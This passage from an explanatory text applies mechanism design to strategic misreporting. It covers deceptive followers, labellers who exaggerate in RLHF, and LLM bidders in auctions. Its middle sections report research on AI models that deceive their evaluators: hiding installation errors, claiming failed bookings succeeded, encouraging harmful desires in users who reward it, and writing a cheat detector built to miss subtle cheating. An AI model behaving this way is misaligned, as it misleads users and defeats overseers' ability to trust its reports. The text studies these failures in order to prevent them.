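An honest follower plays b₁ whatever the leader does, because b₁ always earns it more. The leader therefore learns to play a₁, and the follower earns 0.1. If the follower instead answers a₁ with b₂ and a₂ with b₁, the leader earns 0.1 from a₁ and 0.2 from a₂, so a no-regret leader learns to play a₂. The follower gives up 0.05 each time the leader tries a₁, but earns 1 once the leader has settled on a₂.

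This strategy requires the follower to know which responses hurt the leader. Yu and Chen argue that a follower that sees only its own rewards can't manipulate the leader and should give its best response each time. This may understate the risk, since a follower that tried different patterns of response for long enough could notice which ones changed the leader's behaviour. Yu and Chen also designed a strategy for a follower that gets noisy observations of the leader's rewards and learns from them how best to manipulate the leader.

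Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, work out the follower's best pretence in the general case. In their model, the leader can commit to a random mix of actions, and its *guaranteed payoff* is the most it can secure whatever the follower does. They prove that a follower can use false payoffs to bring about any outcome that gives the leader at least this much, but no others. If an outcome gave the leader less, the leader would switch to the strategy that secures the guarantee.

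The follower can therefore find its best pretence as follows:

1. Calculate the leader's guaranteed payoff.
2. For each of its own actions, find the leader strategy that gives the follower the highest true payoff while giving the leader at least the guarantee.
3. Choose the best of these outcomes and construct false payoffs that lead to it.

The second step is to solve a linear program for each action. Birmpas and colleagues prove that the whole calculation takes polynomial time, so the work grows manageably with the size of the game. In earlier work on general Stackelberg games, the follower could choose only from a limited list of false payoff tables.

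In Yu and Chen's table, a leader that plays a₁ a third of the time guarantees itself about 0.233 however the follower responds. A follower that responds with b₁ earns 0.7 on average, the most it can get. It can bring this about by acting as if its payoffs were the negative of the leader's. The 0.7 is lower than the earlier payoff of 1 because Yu and Chen's leader chooses a single action in each round and can guarantee itself only 0.2. Randomising therefore gives this leader some protection, though it would earn more, 0.3, from an honest follower.

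The follower in this example pretends to be indifferent between its two actions at the leader's chosen mix. Birmpas and colleagues also show how the follower can avoid relying on this indifference. Unless the leader's payoffs contain certain exact ties, the follower can make the outcome it wants the only equilibrium while giving up an arbitrarily small amount of its own payoff. Its responses are all consistent with some possible set of payoffs, so the leader can't expose the pretence by looking for contradictions.

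### A leader that expects the pretence

A leader can sometimes change its strategy to make the pretence unprofitable. Gan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*, illustrate this with a ranger who can patrol only one of two areas and a poacher who raids one of them. The poacher is equally likely to be type A or type B. If he isn't caught, a type-A poacher gains 3 in area 1 and 1/3 in area 2, while a type-B poacher gains 1 in either area. Both types lose 1 if caught. The ranger gains 1 for catching a poacher in area 1 and 0.99 in area 2, and loses 1 if the poacher escapes.

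Against a known type A, the ranger's best strategy is to patrol area 1 three quarters of the time, which gives the poacher an average payoff of 0. Against a known type B, the ranger divides its time equally. A type-A poacher therefore gains by acting like type B until the ranger divides its time equally, then raiding area 1 for an average payoff of 1.

A ranger who seems to face a type-B poacher can fix this by patrolling area 1 very slightly more than half the time. A real type-B poacher then prefers area 2, so a type-A poacher pretending to be type B must raid area 2 as well. It loses about 1/3 on average by doing so, and therefore does better by being honest. The ranger earns about 0.25 on average, compared with zero for a ranger who ignores possible deception.

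Such a remedy is much harder to find in larger games. Gan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee even a reasonable approximation to the leader's best plan unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The problem becomes manageable if the leader may choose its strategy for each type at random and requires honesty to be the best choice for every type.

A follower's pretence can also help the leader. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect, but each has a reason to defect. If the follower convinces the leader that it prefers mutual cooperation and then cooperates, both players are better off. A designer should therefore measure how much the leader gains or loses from a pretence, as well as how much the follower gains.

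### Workers who moved their income between tax years

Learning agents have exploited the timing of a rule in a simulated economy. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) used reinforcement learning to train both workers and a planner that taxed them. The workers gathered wood and stone, traded, and built houses. Some could earn more from building than others, but the planner couldn't observe these differences. Each simulation ran for ten tax years of 100 steps. At the start of each year, the planner set a tax rate for each income bracket, and it divided the revenue equally among the workers.

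Training two sides at once is unstable because each side keeps changing the other's incentives. Zheng and colleagues therefore introduced the disutility of work gradually, then exposed the workers to highly random taxes so that they learned to respond to many different rates. The planner started to optimise its own taxes only after that.

High-income workers learned to vary their earnings from year to year so that more of their income fell into brackets with low rates. In the main version with four workers, the planner's rates were highest on income between 39 and 160 coins and lowest in the brackets just below and above that range.

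A simplified schedule shows why this makes uneven earnings attractive. Suppose the rate is 10% on the first 40 coins, 60% on the next 120 and 10% on everything above 160. A worker who earns 160 coins in each of two years pays 76 a year, or 152 in total. A worker who earns the same amount unevenly, with 280 in one year and 40 in the other, pays 88 and 4, or 92. If the rates were 10%, 30% and 60%, the uneven earner would pay 116 over the two years and the steady one 80. This fits the finding that the workers did not use the trick under a simplified version of the US federal income tax, whose rates rise with income.

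The planner saw each worker's true income but not their ability to earn, which it had to infer from income. By choosing when to earn, a worker could change the income the planner saw in any one year without misreporting it in the ordinary sense. A designer who tests only false statements of income would miss this strategy.

Despite the tax avoidance, the planner scored higher than a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez on both of the welfare measures that Zheng and colleagues used. The formula calculates the best tax rates for a simpler economy in which everyone makes a single decision.

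| Gain over the Saez formula | 4 workers | 10 workers |
|---|---|---|
| Average utility, weighted towards low earners | over 8% | over 2% |
| Equality multiplied by productivity | over 12% | 8.6% |

The comparison was reasonably fair to the Saez formula, because Zheng and colleagues searched for the *elasticity* of income (how strongly income responds to tax rates) at which the formula performed best. A standard estimate from the simulated workers' incomes and taxes gave about 0.87, but the formula worked best at about 3. They attribute much of the difference to interactions between workers, which the formula ignores. For instance, when a high tax rate led the most skilled builder to buy fewer materials, the workers who sold those materials earned less.

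We can learn little about real taxes from these results. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the ranking of tax systems depends on the chosen measure of welfare and on people not responding in ways the simulation leaves out. The simulated workers could choose when and how much to earn, but they couldn't hide income. A planner trained against one form of avoidance may be vulnerable to another that these workers couldn't attempt.

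### A labeller who exaggerates

Developers often train language models on human preferences. People called labellers compare pairs of answers, software estimates a reward from their choices, and reinforcement learning adjusts the model to earn more of it. This process is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. It is a mechanism in which the labellers' preferences are the reports and the trained model is the outcome. (The trained model may also learn to mislead its raters, which is a separate problem.)

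A labeller who cares about the final model may gain by exaggerating. Comparisons usually ask only which answer is better, but software can infer the strength of a preference from how consistently the labeller chooses. Under the standard model, the probability of choosing answer x over answer y is

e^r(x) / (e^r(x) + e^r(y)),

where r is the reward the labeller assigns to each answer. If the rewards differ by 1, the labeller chooses the better answer about 73% of the time. A labeller who chooses it 95% of the time appears to have a preference almost three times as strong.

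Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* with two labellers and two features, which could be detail and warmth. The first labeller cares only about detail and the second only about warmth. Answer A scores 0.5 on both features, while answer B scores 0.75 on detail and zero on warmth. The developer wants the answer with the highest total value.

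| | True value to labeller 1 | True value to labeller 2 | True total | Total after the lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.5 | 0.5 | **1** | 0.5 |
| Answer B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | **0.75** |

If both labellers are honest, the model learns to give answer A. Now suppose the first labeller pretends to dislike warmth as much as it likes detail. Its reported value for answer A falls to zero, so the model learns to give answer B. The first labeller gains 0.25 and the second loses 0.5.

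Labellers can also manipulate a method designed to help the worst-off labeller. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that the same lie works against one such method, MaxMin-RLHF, if the second labeller cares equally about both features. The first labeller makes itself look worst off under answer A by pretending to dislike warmth.

The harm can be much greater than in this example. Suppose nobody cares whether an answer uses bullet points, but the answer that one labeller slightly prefers uses many of them. That labeller can claim a very strong preference for bullet points and get the answer it prefers. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct such a case, in which the labeller gains almost nothing and the others lose nearly all the value they would have received. With features of suitable size, one lie reduces the total value from about 1 to 0.01.

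A developer can check for this problem by replacing one labeller's choices with exaggerated ones, retraining the model, and scoring the result by that labeller's honest preferences. The developer has to score the final model, not just the estimated reward, because a false report can change the estimated reward without changing the model's answers.

### What strategyproof feedback costs

Making the process fully strategyproof can, in the worst case, severely limit which rules can be used, as the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem mentioned earlier shows. Among voting rules that pick one alternative from the voters' rankings, every deterministic strategyproof rule is a dictatorship if voters may rank the alternatives in any order and at least three can win.

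Kleine Buening and colleagues apply the theorem by treating answers as alternatives and labellers as voters. Suppose one of k labellers is the dictator. The dictator values answer X at 1 and answer Y at just under 1. Everyone else values Y at 1 and X at almost 0. Y has a total value of nearly k, but the model learns to give X, whose total is about 1.

A strategyproof rule could avoid having a dictator by always choosing between the same two answers, but both might be nearly worthless to everyone. Choosing the dictator at random doesn't solve the problem either. If each of k labellers has a different favourite, worth 1 to them and nothing to the others, they might all share a second choice worth almost 1 to each. Any dictator would then pick an answer worth 1 in total over one worth nearly k.

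Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method with k labellers achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total, or a tenth with ten labellers. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because the loss comes from the rule rather than from errors in estimating preferences. The loss could be far smaller when labellers mostly agree.

### Using the median to limit exaggeration

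The theorem assumes that any set of preferences is possible. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid its conclusion by restricting the problem and accepting a small misreport gain. They assume that each labeller's reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that the model can adjust every feature independently of the others. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, then works as follows:

1. Estimate each labeller's weights from its choices, using the weights that make those choices most likely.
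2. Work out a range of weights that could plausibly have produced the choices.
3. For each feature, take the median weight across labellers, and repeat this for every plausible combination of weights.
4. Score each possible model by the lowest total reward it would receive under any of these medians.
5. Choose the model with the highest score.

The median stops a labeller from gaining influence by exaggerating. Suppose three labellers weight a feature at −0.5, 0.2 and 0.5. Both the average and the median are positive, so the model would learn to favour the feature. If the first labeller reports −5 instead, the average falls to about −1.4 and the model would learn to avoid the feature, but the median stays at 0.2. The first labeller could change the median only by reporting a weight above 0.2, which would push the model further from what that labeller wants.

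If the reported weights are known exactly, no labeller can gain by lying, whatever the others report. With a limited number of comparisons, estimation errors can push a median across zero and give a labeller some reason to lie. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the gain from lying is at most of order κ√(d/n), ignoring logarithms, where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons per labeller, and κ is larger when those comparisons reveal less about the possible models. The developer can reduce κ by choosing more informative comparisons, and a labeller can't change it by answering falsely.

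The guarantee assumes that features are independent, which removes much of the difficulty. It doesn't cover cases like the earlier example, where more detail came at the expense of warmth and the first labeller lied to influence that trade-off. It also doesn't cover rewards that aren't simple weighted sums, which Kleine Buening and colleagues leave to future work.

The method may also fail to choose the best model even if everyone is honest. Its guarantee relies on the median approaching the average as the number of labellers grows, which is reasonable if preferences are spread symmetrically around the average but can fail otherwise. For example, if two thirds of labellers give a feature a weight of 0.1 and one third give it −1, the median is 0.1 and the average is about −0.27. Adding more labellers in the same proportions doesn't close the gap. The median limits the effect of extreme reports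 whether or not they are true, so protecting the result from exaggerated preferences also means ignoring real strong ones.

When there are more labellers, each one also needs to supply more data. One term in the bound on the loss in total reward grows in proportion to k/√n, where k is the number of labellers and n is the number of comparisons from each. Keeping that term constant with four times as many labellers takes sixteen times as many comparisons from each.

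### Competitors who train a model together

In *federated learning*, several organisations train a shared model without handing over their raw data. Each one calculates an update from its own data, and a coordinator averages the updates. If the organisations compete, one of them may want the others to have a worse model.

A simplified case with two firms shows the incentive to report falsely. Each firm estimates the same quantity with a mean squared error of 1, and their errors are independent. If both report honestly, the average of their estimates has a mean squared error of 0.5, so both benefit. But suppose the first firm adds a random number with a variance of 9 to its report. The error of the published average rises to 2.75, which is worse than that of the second firm's own estimate. The first firm knows what number it added, so it can subtract half of it from the published average to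 recover the average of the honest estimates.

If the second firm knows how noisy the other's reports are, it can give them less weight. Its error then falls to about 0.91, only slightly better than working alone. The false reports no longer mislead the firm, but it still loses most of the benefit of collaboration.

The coordinator could charge each firm c times the squared difference between the two reports, and refund the amount that honest firms would pay on average. Adding noise with variance s² would then cost the first firm an extra cs² on average, and raise the second firm's error by s²/4 if that firm relies on the published average. If each unit of the second firm's error is worth w to the first firm, a charge with c above w/4 makes the noise unprofitable. This resembles *peer prediction*, which pays participants according to how their reports compare with those of others.

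The charge has two weaknesses. The honest firm also pays more when its rival adds noise, and the rival may welcome that. If the firms serve different customers, their honest estimates will differ, so the charge gives each firm a reason to report what it expects the other to report.

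## Checking the reward of a model that reports on its own work

A model can mislead the labeller who rates its work, just as a labeller can mislead the developer who trains the model. Suppose a model writes software and then describes what it did. The labeller reads the description, looks at some of the output and gives a rating, and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely. This is also a mechanism, with the model's report as the message and the rating as the payment. The rating depends only on what the labeller sees, but the developer cares about everything the model did.

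### When the worse policy gets the better rating

Call the model's whole way of working and reporting its *policy*. Let J be a policy's true average value, S its average rating, and e = S − J the evaluator's error in its favour. For an honest policy h and a cover-up c,

S(c) − S(h) = [e(c) − e(h)] − [J(h) − J(c)].

The cover-up therefore gets the better rating exactly when the evaluator's extra error in its favour is larger than its loss in true value.

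Suppose the honest policy is worth 0.7 and the evaluator rates it 0.7. The cover-up, in which the model skips the hard part of the job and hides this, is worth only 0.5, but the evaluator rates it 0.9. The evaluator's error of 0.4 is larger than the 0.2 loss in true value, so the cover-up scores 0.2 higher than the honest policy and training favours it. If the evaluator overrated the cover-up by less than 0.2, training would favour the honest policy.

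Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, proved a result of this kind for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, restate it as the inequality used here. If careful audits show that every policy's rating is within 0.05 of its true value, the inequality implies that the true value of the highest-rated policy is at most 0.1 below that of the best policy.

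A policy can win in training without deceiving anyone. Lang and colleagues split the evaluator's error into overestimation and underestimation, and average each over everything the policy does. A policy can raise its rating by increasing the first, which they call *deceptive inflation*, or by giving up some true value to reduce the second, which they call *overjustification*. For example, a model that works well but leaves a sparse log might have a true value of 0.7 but get a rating of 0.5 from a suspicious evaluator. A model that wastes time documenting every step might have a true value of 0.6 and get a rating of 0.6. Training favours the second model, even though the evaluator has no false beliefs about it. They prove that if training on partial observations selects a policy that isn't truly the best, that policy must show at least one of these faults compared with the best one.

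Their main example is an assistant that installs software and can suppress error messages. The numbers here are simpler than theirs. A successful installation is worth 2, a failure with a visible error −1, and a failure with a hidden error −2, because the user doesn't know there is something to fix. Leaving the system alone is worth 0. Installation succeeds half the time, and every success leaves a message in the log. If the log is empty, the evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance the assistant hid a failure and an 80% chance it did nothing, so it rates an empty log at 0.2 × (−2) = −0.4.

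| Policy | True value | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Don't install | 0 | −0.4 |
| Install and show errors | **0.5** | 0.5 |
| Install and hide errors | 0 | **0.8** |

The assistant learns to hide errors unless the evaluator estimates the chance of a hidden failure at more than 50%, in which case it would learn to show them. Lang and colleagues calculated such a threshold for their own version, and in simulations the trained policy switched exactly where they predicted.

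Unlike the buyers in the earlier disclosure models, this evaluator doesn't work out how often silence hides bad news. If it knew that the assistant always tried to install and always hid errors, it would treat silence as proof of failure and rate that policy at 0, its true value. Lang and colleagues prove that ratings are right on average if the evaluator knows the policy and reasons perfectly, but they call this case unrealistic. The policy keeps changing during training, so what the evaluator learned about silence earlier may no longer hold.

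The developer could instead correct for the evaluator's beliefs. In four small simulated cases where ordinary training chose the wrong policy, Lang and colleagues retrained with the evaluator's beliefs included in the calculation, and found the best policy in three. They attributed one of those successes to luck, because the feedback didn't contain enough information to identify the right values. In the installation example, a success message looks the same whether or not the assistant was suppressing errors, so no number of comparisons can show how much the user minds the suppression. The correction also requires the developer to know what the evaluator believes, which is harder with real people than with simulated ones.

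The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, a fixed link between what happens and what the evaluator sees, and training that finds the best-rated policy. It doesn't show that training will find a cover-up in practice, which has to be tested by experiment.

### Lies that pay and lies that go unnoticed

An evaluator that fails to detect a lie doesn't always reward it. We can check whether it does by holding the work fixed and changing only the report. In the cover-up example, the work is worth 0.5, and the evaluator would rate it 0.5 if the model described it accurately. The false description gets 0.9, so lying raises the model's reward by 0.4, which is the misreport gain.

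Now suppose the evaluator runs the finished software, scores the result, and ignores the model's account of how it tested the code. A model that claims to have run tests it never ran gets the same score for the same software as one that admits it didn't run them. The misreport gain is zero, as with the tied bids in a second-price auction, so training doesn't push the model towards or away from lying. If the model's earlier training left it with a tendency to invent test results, it will probably keep inventing them.

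If an evaluator requires an account of testing before it passes the work but can't tell whether the tests were run, the model can pass by claiming to have run them, without the effort of doing so. An undetected lie is harmless to training only if the truth would have earned the same rating. When the evaluator rates success above an admitted failure and can't tell real success from claimed success, it rewards the model for lying about failure.

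If the reward gives lies a higher score than honest reports, more training will make the lying worse until someone changes the reward. If the reward merely fails to detect lies, the developer needs to add some other pressure towards honesty, but that pressure doesn't have to outweigh the existing reward.

### What human feedback taught models in 2024

Two experiments in 2024 tested whether ordinary training on feedback produces this behaviour. They used small models that are now well behind the best available, so their results are better evidence about the incentive than about current systems.

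Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models on two tasks and then had people check the results. In the reading task, a model was given a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote code for a difficult problem. The researchers didn't tell the models to mislead anyone. For reading, they used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbots' answers. For programming, they rewarded a solution if it passed the problem's two simplest tests, which stood in for the quick tests that evaluators tend to write.

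The researchers recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience. Readers had three minutes per answer and programmers had ten. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, percentage points | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
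| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed in any of the three. In the earlier equation's terms, true value stayed roughly the same, so nearly all of the rise in ratings came from a larger error in the models' favour.

Programmers checked the trained model's code with no less care, spending slightly longer on it (558 seconds against 540 before training) and writing slightly more tests. But the code was harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, and some incorrect programs passed all of them. In the reading task, the trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers.

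The most useful comparison is a control in which Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness. These models became more accurate, and when they were wrong, they misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

It is less clear that the models deceived anyone in the strict sense, which requires that the model not believe its own answer. The researchers tried a *probe*, a detector that reads a model's internal activity. A similar method had been almost perfect at catching a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but the probe did little better than chance on the trained programming model. This model may have known about its errors in a form that the probe couldn't read, or it may have learned to write code that looks right without knowing about the errors. In either case,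 the ratings can mislead a developer who relies on them.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. In one setting, a user asks the assistant to book something such as a flight, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. If the assistant mentions the error, the user tends to give a thumbs-down.

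The assistant behaved almost entirely well at first. Within a few rounds of training, it learned to respond to a failed booking by saying that it had succeeded, asking for more details as though nothing had gone wrong, or casting doubt on the trip so that the user might give up on it. This reward favors lies in the sense above, because the assistant gets a better rating for a failed booking when it hides the failure.

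In another setting, simulated users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful desire, such as a wish to take drugs. Some users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them, and their background descriptions gave clues about which ones would. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage them while giving the rest appropriate advice. After training, it scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. A developer who looked only at average behaviour would also miss the problem, since 98 in 100 conversations would be fine.

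Williams and colleagues also used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove conversations it judged harmful from the training data. With this filter, the assistant in the booking setting stopped claiming false successes but learned to talk users out of booking instead, a way of hiding the failure that was still rewarded. Mixing in general safety examples, even as 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour.

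No real users took part, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made simulated users reward bad behaviour. They concede that one of their four settings is unrealistic. They argue that a model can find users who reward bad behaviour even if they are a small minority. The result with 2% supports this, provided that real users also leave clues the model can use. Raters who work for the developer are harder to target, because the model usually knows nothing about the individual who will rate it.

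More recent work extends the concern to models that use tools. Li and colleagues report several kinds of deception in small agents that role-play, search and shop. They also train a monitor to expose this deception. They cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and others in which a production model was asked to build a detector for models that cheat on their rewards, and wrote a plausible one designed to overlook subtle cheating.

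### Training models to win customers, votes and attention

The evaluator in Wen's experiment at least wanted the correct answer. A customer choosing between two advertisements may be unable to check either. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to compete for such an audience.

The experiment covered three markets. In sales, a model wrote a pitch for an electronics product from its Amazon description. In elections, it wrote a campaign statement from a real candidate's biography, and on social media it wrote a post about a news article. The models were instructed to stay truthful.

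1. The model writes two messages from the same source, along with its reasoning.
2. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini with different life stories, read both messages, comment on them and choose one.
3. The model trains on the message that the majority chose and on the reasoning behind it.
4. In a second version, called *text feedback*, the model also learns to predict the audience's comments.

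El and Zou trained two open models of about eight billion parameters, Qwen and Llama, on 1,024 sources in each market and tested them on another 1,024. After training with text feedback, Qwen won 50.5% of comparisons against its untrained version in sales, 53.0% in elections, and 57.5% on social media. Llama won 55.9%, 54.9%, and 52.4%, respectively.

A stronger model, GPT-4o, then compared each message with its source and flagged harmful content. These are the shares of messages it flagged before training and after training with text feedback.

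| Flagged content | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Populist rhetoric in elections | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |

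Nine of the ten pairs rose. Some of the false claims were small. One pitch said that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention, and one post changed the death toll of a bombing from "at least 78" to 80.

El and Zou report the largest increase in disinformation, 188.6%, for Qwen on social media, from 17 flagged posts out of 1,024 to about 49. This result is also one of the most reliable, since it barely changed when they ran the judge three times. But Llama's disinformation on social media fell by 29% while its posts won more attention.

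The figures for sales are much weaker. The paper's summary sets a 6.3% gain in sales beside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these come from different versions of Llama. The version that gained 6.3 points, which trained only on winning messages, had a 5.7% rise in misrepresentation. The 14.0% belongs to the version with text feedback, which gained 5.9 points. And in two of the judge's three runs, this version and the untrained Llama had exactly the same rate of misrepresentation, 2.54%. The whole rise comes from the remaining run. (The summary's election figures also combine a gain by Llama with increases in harm by Qwen. Its social media figures do come from a single model.)

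El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, sex, education, income and where they lived instead of by life story. The models again won more often, but the increase in harm was less consistent.

| Flagged content | Average change, life stories | Average change, demographic profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | +29.1% | +18.0% |
| Disinformation in elections | +25.4% | 0.0% |
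| Populist rhetoric in elections | +9.8% | +19.3% |
| Disinformation on social media | +71.1% | +9.2% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media | +22.1% | −5.7% |

These averages weight each percentage change equally, which exaggerates increases from a low starting point. For disinformation on social media with the first audience, Qwen's large percentage increase started from a low rate and Llama's decrease from a higher one, so the average share of flagged posts rose only from about 4.7% to 5.2%, or by 11%.

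People also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). This is good evidence that skill learned on a simulated audience carries over to real readers. It doesn't show that false claims persuaded those readers, since they compared whole pitches and few of the pitches contained false claims.

The main results also don't show whether the reward favored false claims. The simulated customers saw only the pitches, so they couldn't have penalized a pitch for inventing a material. But the version of Qwen trained only on winning sales pitches had a 57% rise in misrepresentation and won just 50.1% of comparisons, so its extra false claims gave it almost no advantage. Training may have taught the models to write more specific and enthusiastic copy, with false details as a side effect. A direct test would be to add one false detail to a true pitch and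 measure how much more often the customers chose it.

El and Zou checked the judge against human labels on only 20 messages for each kind of harm. Where the judge flags 1% or 2% of messages, a small rate of false alarms could account for much of what it finds. El and Zou also suggest that real users, who know things the simulated users don't, might penalise made-up claims and so weaken the effect. The study is reasonable evidence that training for approval can increase false claims without anyone asking for them, but weak evidence that it always does or that the effect is any particular size.

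### Grading that rewards guessing

An evaluator who knows every right answer can still reward a model for hiding its doubt. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one or for "I don't know". *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists several widely used benchmarks graded this way, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and SWE-bench. If a model is 30% sure of an answer, its expected score is 0.3 points for giving it and zero for saying "I don't know".

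Suppose a test has 100 questions with four options each. A model knows 60 answers and has no idea about the rest. If it says it doesn't know the other 40, it scores 60 and states nothing false. If it guesses, on average it scores 70 and makes 30 false statements. A developer who picks models by their scores will pick a model that guesses over one that admits what it doesn't know.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that confident falsehoods start as ordinary statistical errors, because a model that learns from text can't always tell facts from plausible alternatives. In their view, the falsehoods persist because later training and testing reward the model for guessing when it is uncertain. They propose changing the scoring of the benchmarks that developers already compete on, and doubt that additional tests for false statements would be enough.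 For instance, if a wrong answer lost a third of a point, a blind guess among four options would gain nothing on average.

Such a guess is a misreport if the model presents a 30% chance as knowledge, but it need not be deception. Sometimes the model treats the false answer as fact, which makes it an error. Even when the model is unsure, the grader has the answer key and isn't misled. Under Ward and colleagues' test for intention, the guess would be deceptive only if the model made it in order to create a false belief. An exam guesser would give the same answer whatever the grader believed, because only a correct answer earns the point. The survey *AI Deception* distinguishes making things up from deception on similar grounds, since a model that makes something up gains nothing from what the listener then does.

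Wrong answers also earn nothing under this grading. It encourages attempts, some of which turn out to be false, whereas in Wen's reading task a wrong answer could earn as much as a right one if the argument was persuasive. The difference disappears if the developer replaces the answer key with a judge that prefers confident answers and can't check them. A confident answer then earns a reward whether or not it is right, so a model that knows it is guessing gains by hiding that.

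A developer can ask a model the same questions twice, first telling it that wrong answers carry no penalty and then that they carry a large one. If the model declines mainly the questions it got wrong the first time, this is some evidence that it could detect some of its uncertainty and left it out of its first answers. If it answers everything as before, it may be unable to detect its uncertainty, or it may have learned to ignore the stated rule.

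## Testing how language-model agents report in auctions and matching

Experimenters can rarely be sure what information a model has about its own work or uncertainty. In an auction, however, they know exactly what a truthful report would be, because they choose the item's value to the agent and state it in the agent's instructions. The same is true of a matching scheme, such as school admissions, if the instructions give each applicant its order of preference.

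A sound test has five steps:

1. Draw a private value or ranking for each agent, explain the rules, and tell the agent to maximise its own payoff.
2. Collect a bid or ranking, and check that the software has read it correctly.
3. Measure how far the report is from the truth.
4. Repeat the test under a manipulable rule, where some false report pays.
5. Repeat it with several models and several wordings of the same rules.

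Without the fourth step, an agent that always reports its true value looks the same as one that does so only because it has worked out that honesty gives it the best outcome.

The experimenter also has to separate profitable misreports from mistakes. One way is to replace a misreport with the truth, keep everyone else's reports the same, and recompute the outcome. Under a strategyproof rule, reporting truthfully never does worse than misreporting, so a misreport is a mistake for any agent pursuing the payoff specified in its instructions.

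### Sealed bids

Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, compared five models with people in seven auction formats. In the simplest formats, three copies of a model bid against each other once, with values spread evenly between 0 and 49. The error score is

100 × (average distance between the bid and the benchmark) / (average benchmark).

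In a second-price auction, the benchmark is the bidder's value. In a first-price auction, it is the equilibrium bid. With three bidders, the equilibrium bid is two thirds of the value, so an honest bid would score 50.

| Bidder | First-price error | Second-price error |
|---|---|---|
| People | 24.8 | 5.6 |
| GPT-4o | 27.6 | 8.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24.1 | 9.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27.1 | 3.0 |
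| GPT-5-mini | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 38.2 | 54.9 |

Shah and colleagues reconstructed the human bids from published averages, and the people had faced four or nine rivals instead of two. They therefore compare only the direction of errors and the ranking of formats. Three of the models, like people, do worse in first-price auctions, but the direction of the errors often differs. In second-price auctions, 67% of human bids were above the bidder's value and 6% were below it. In contrast, 81% of GPT-4o's errors and all of Gemini's were underbids, and only Claude 3.5 Haiku mostly overbid.

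The short plans that models write before bidding suggest a reason. *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) analysed about 14,000 of them from sealed second-price auctions. The most common plan was to bid just below the value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense only if the winner pays its own bid. GPT-4o seems to have followed this same habit under three different payment rules. It announced such a plan in 66% of first-price auctions, 68% of second-price auctions and 60% of third-price auctions, where the winner pays the third-highest bid. Its average bids were 82%, 88% and 88% of its value, while the equilibrium bids with three bidders are 67%, 100% and 200%.

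This habit reduces a bidder's expected profit much more in a first-price auction than in a second-price auction. In a second-price auction against two honest rivals, a bidder that offers 88% of its value gives up about 4% of its expected profit. In a first-price auction against rivals who bid two thirds of their values, a bidder that offers 82% of its value gives up about 18%, unless its value is near the top of the range.

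### Clock auctions and obvious strategyproofness

An *ascending clock auction* follows the same rule as a second-price auction, but bidders don't submit bids. The price rises in small steps, and at each step every remaining bidder either stays or leaves for good. The last remaining bidder wins and pays the price at which the runner-up left. A bidder does best to stay until the price reaches the value it places on the item.

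Both formats are strategyproof, but the clock also has a stronger property, *obvious strategyproofness*, which the economist Shengwu Li introduced in 2017. It means that at every point where an agent could first depart from the truthful strategy, the worst possible outcome of staying truthful is at least as good as the best possible outcome of departing.

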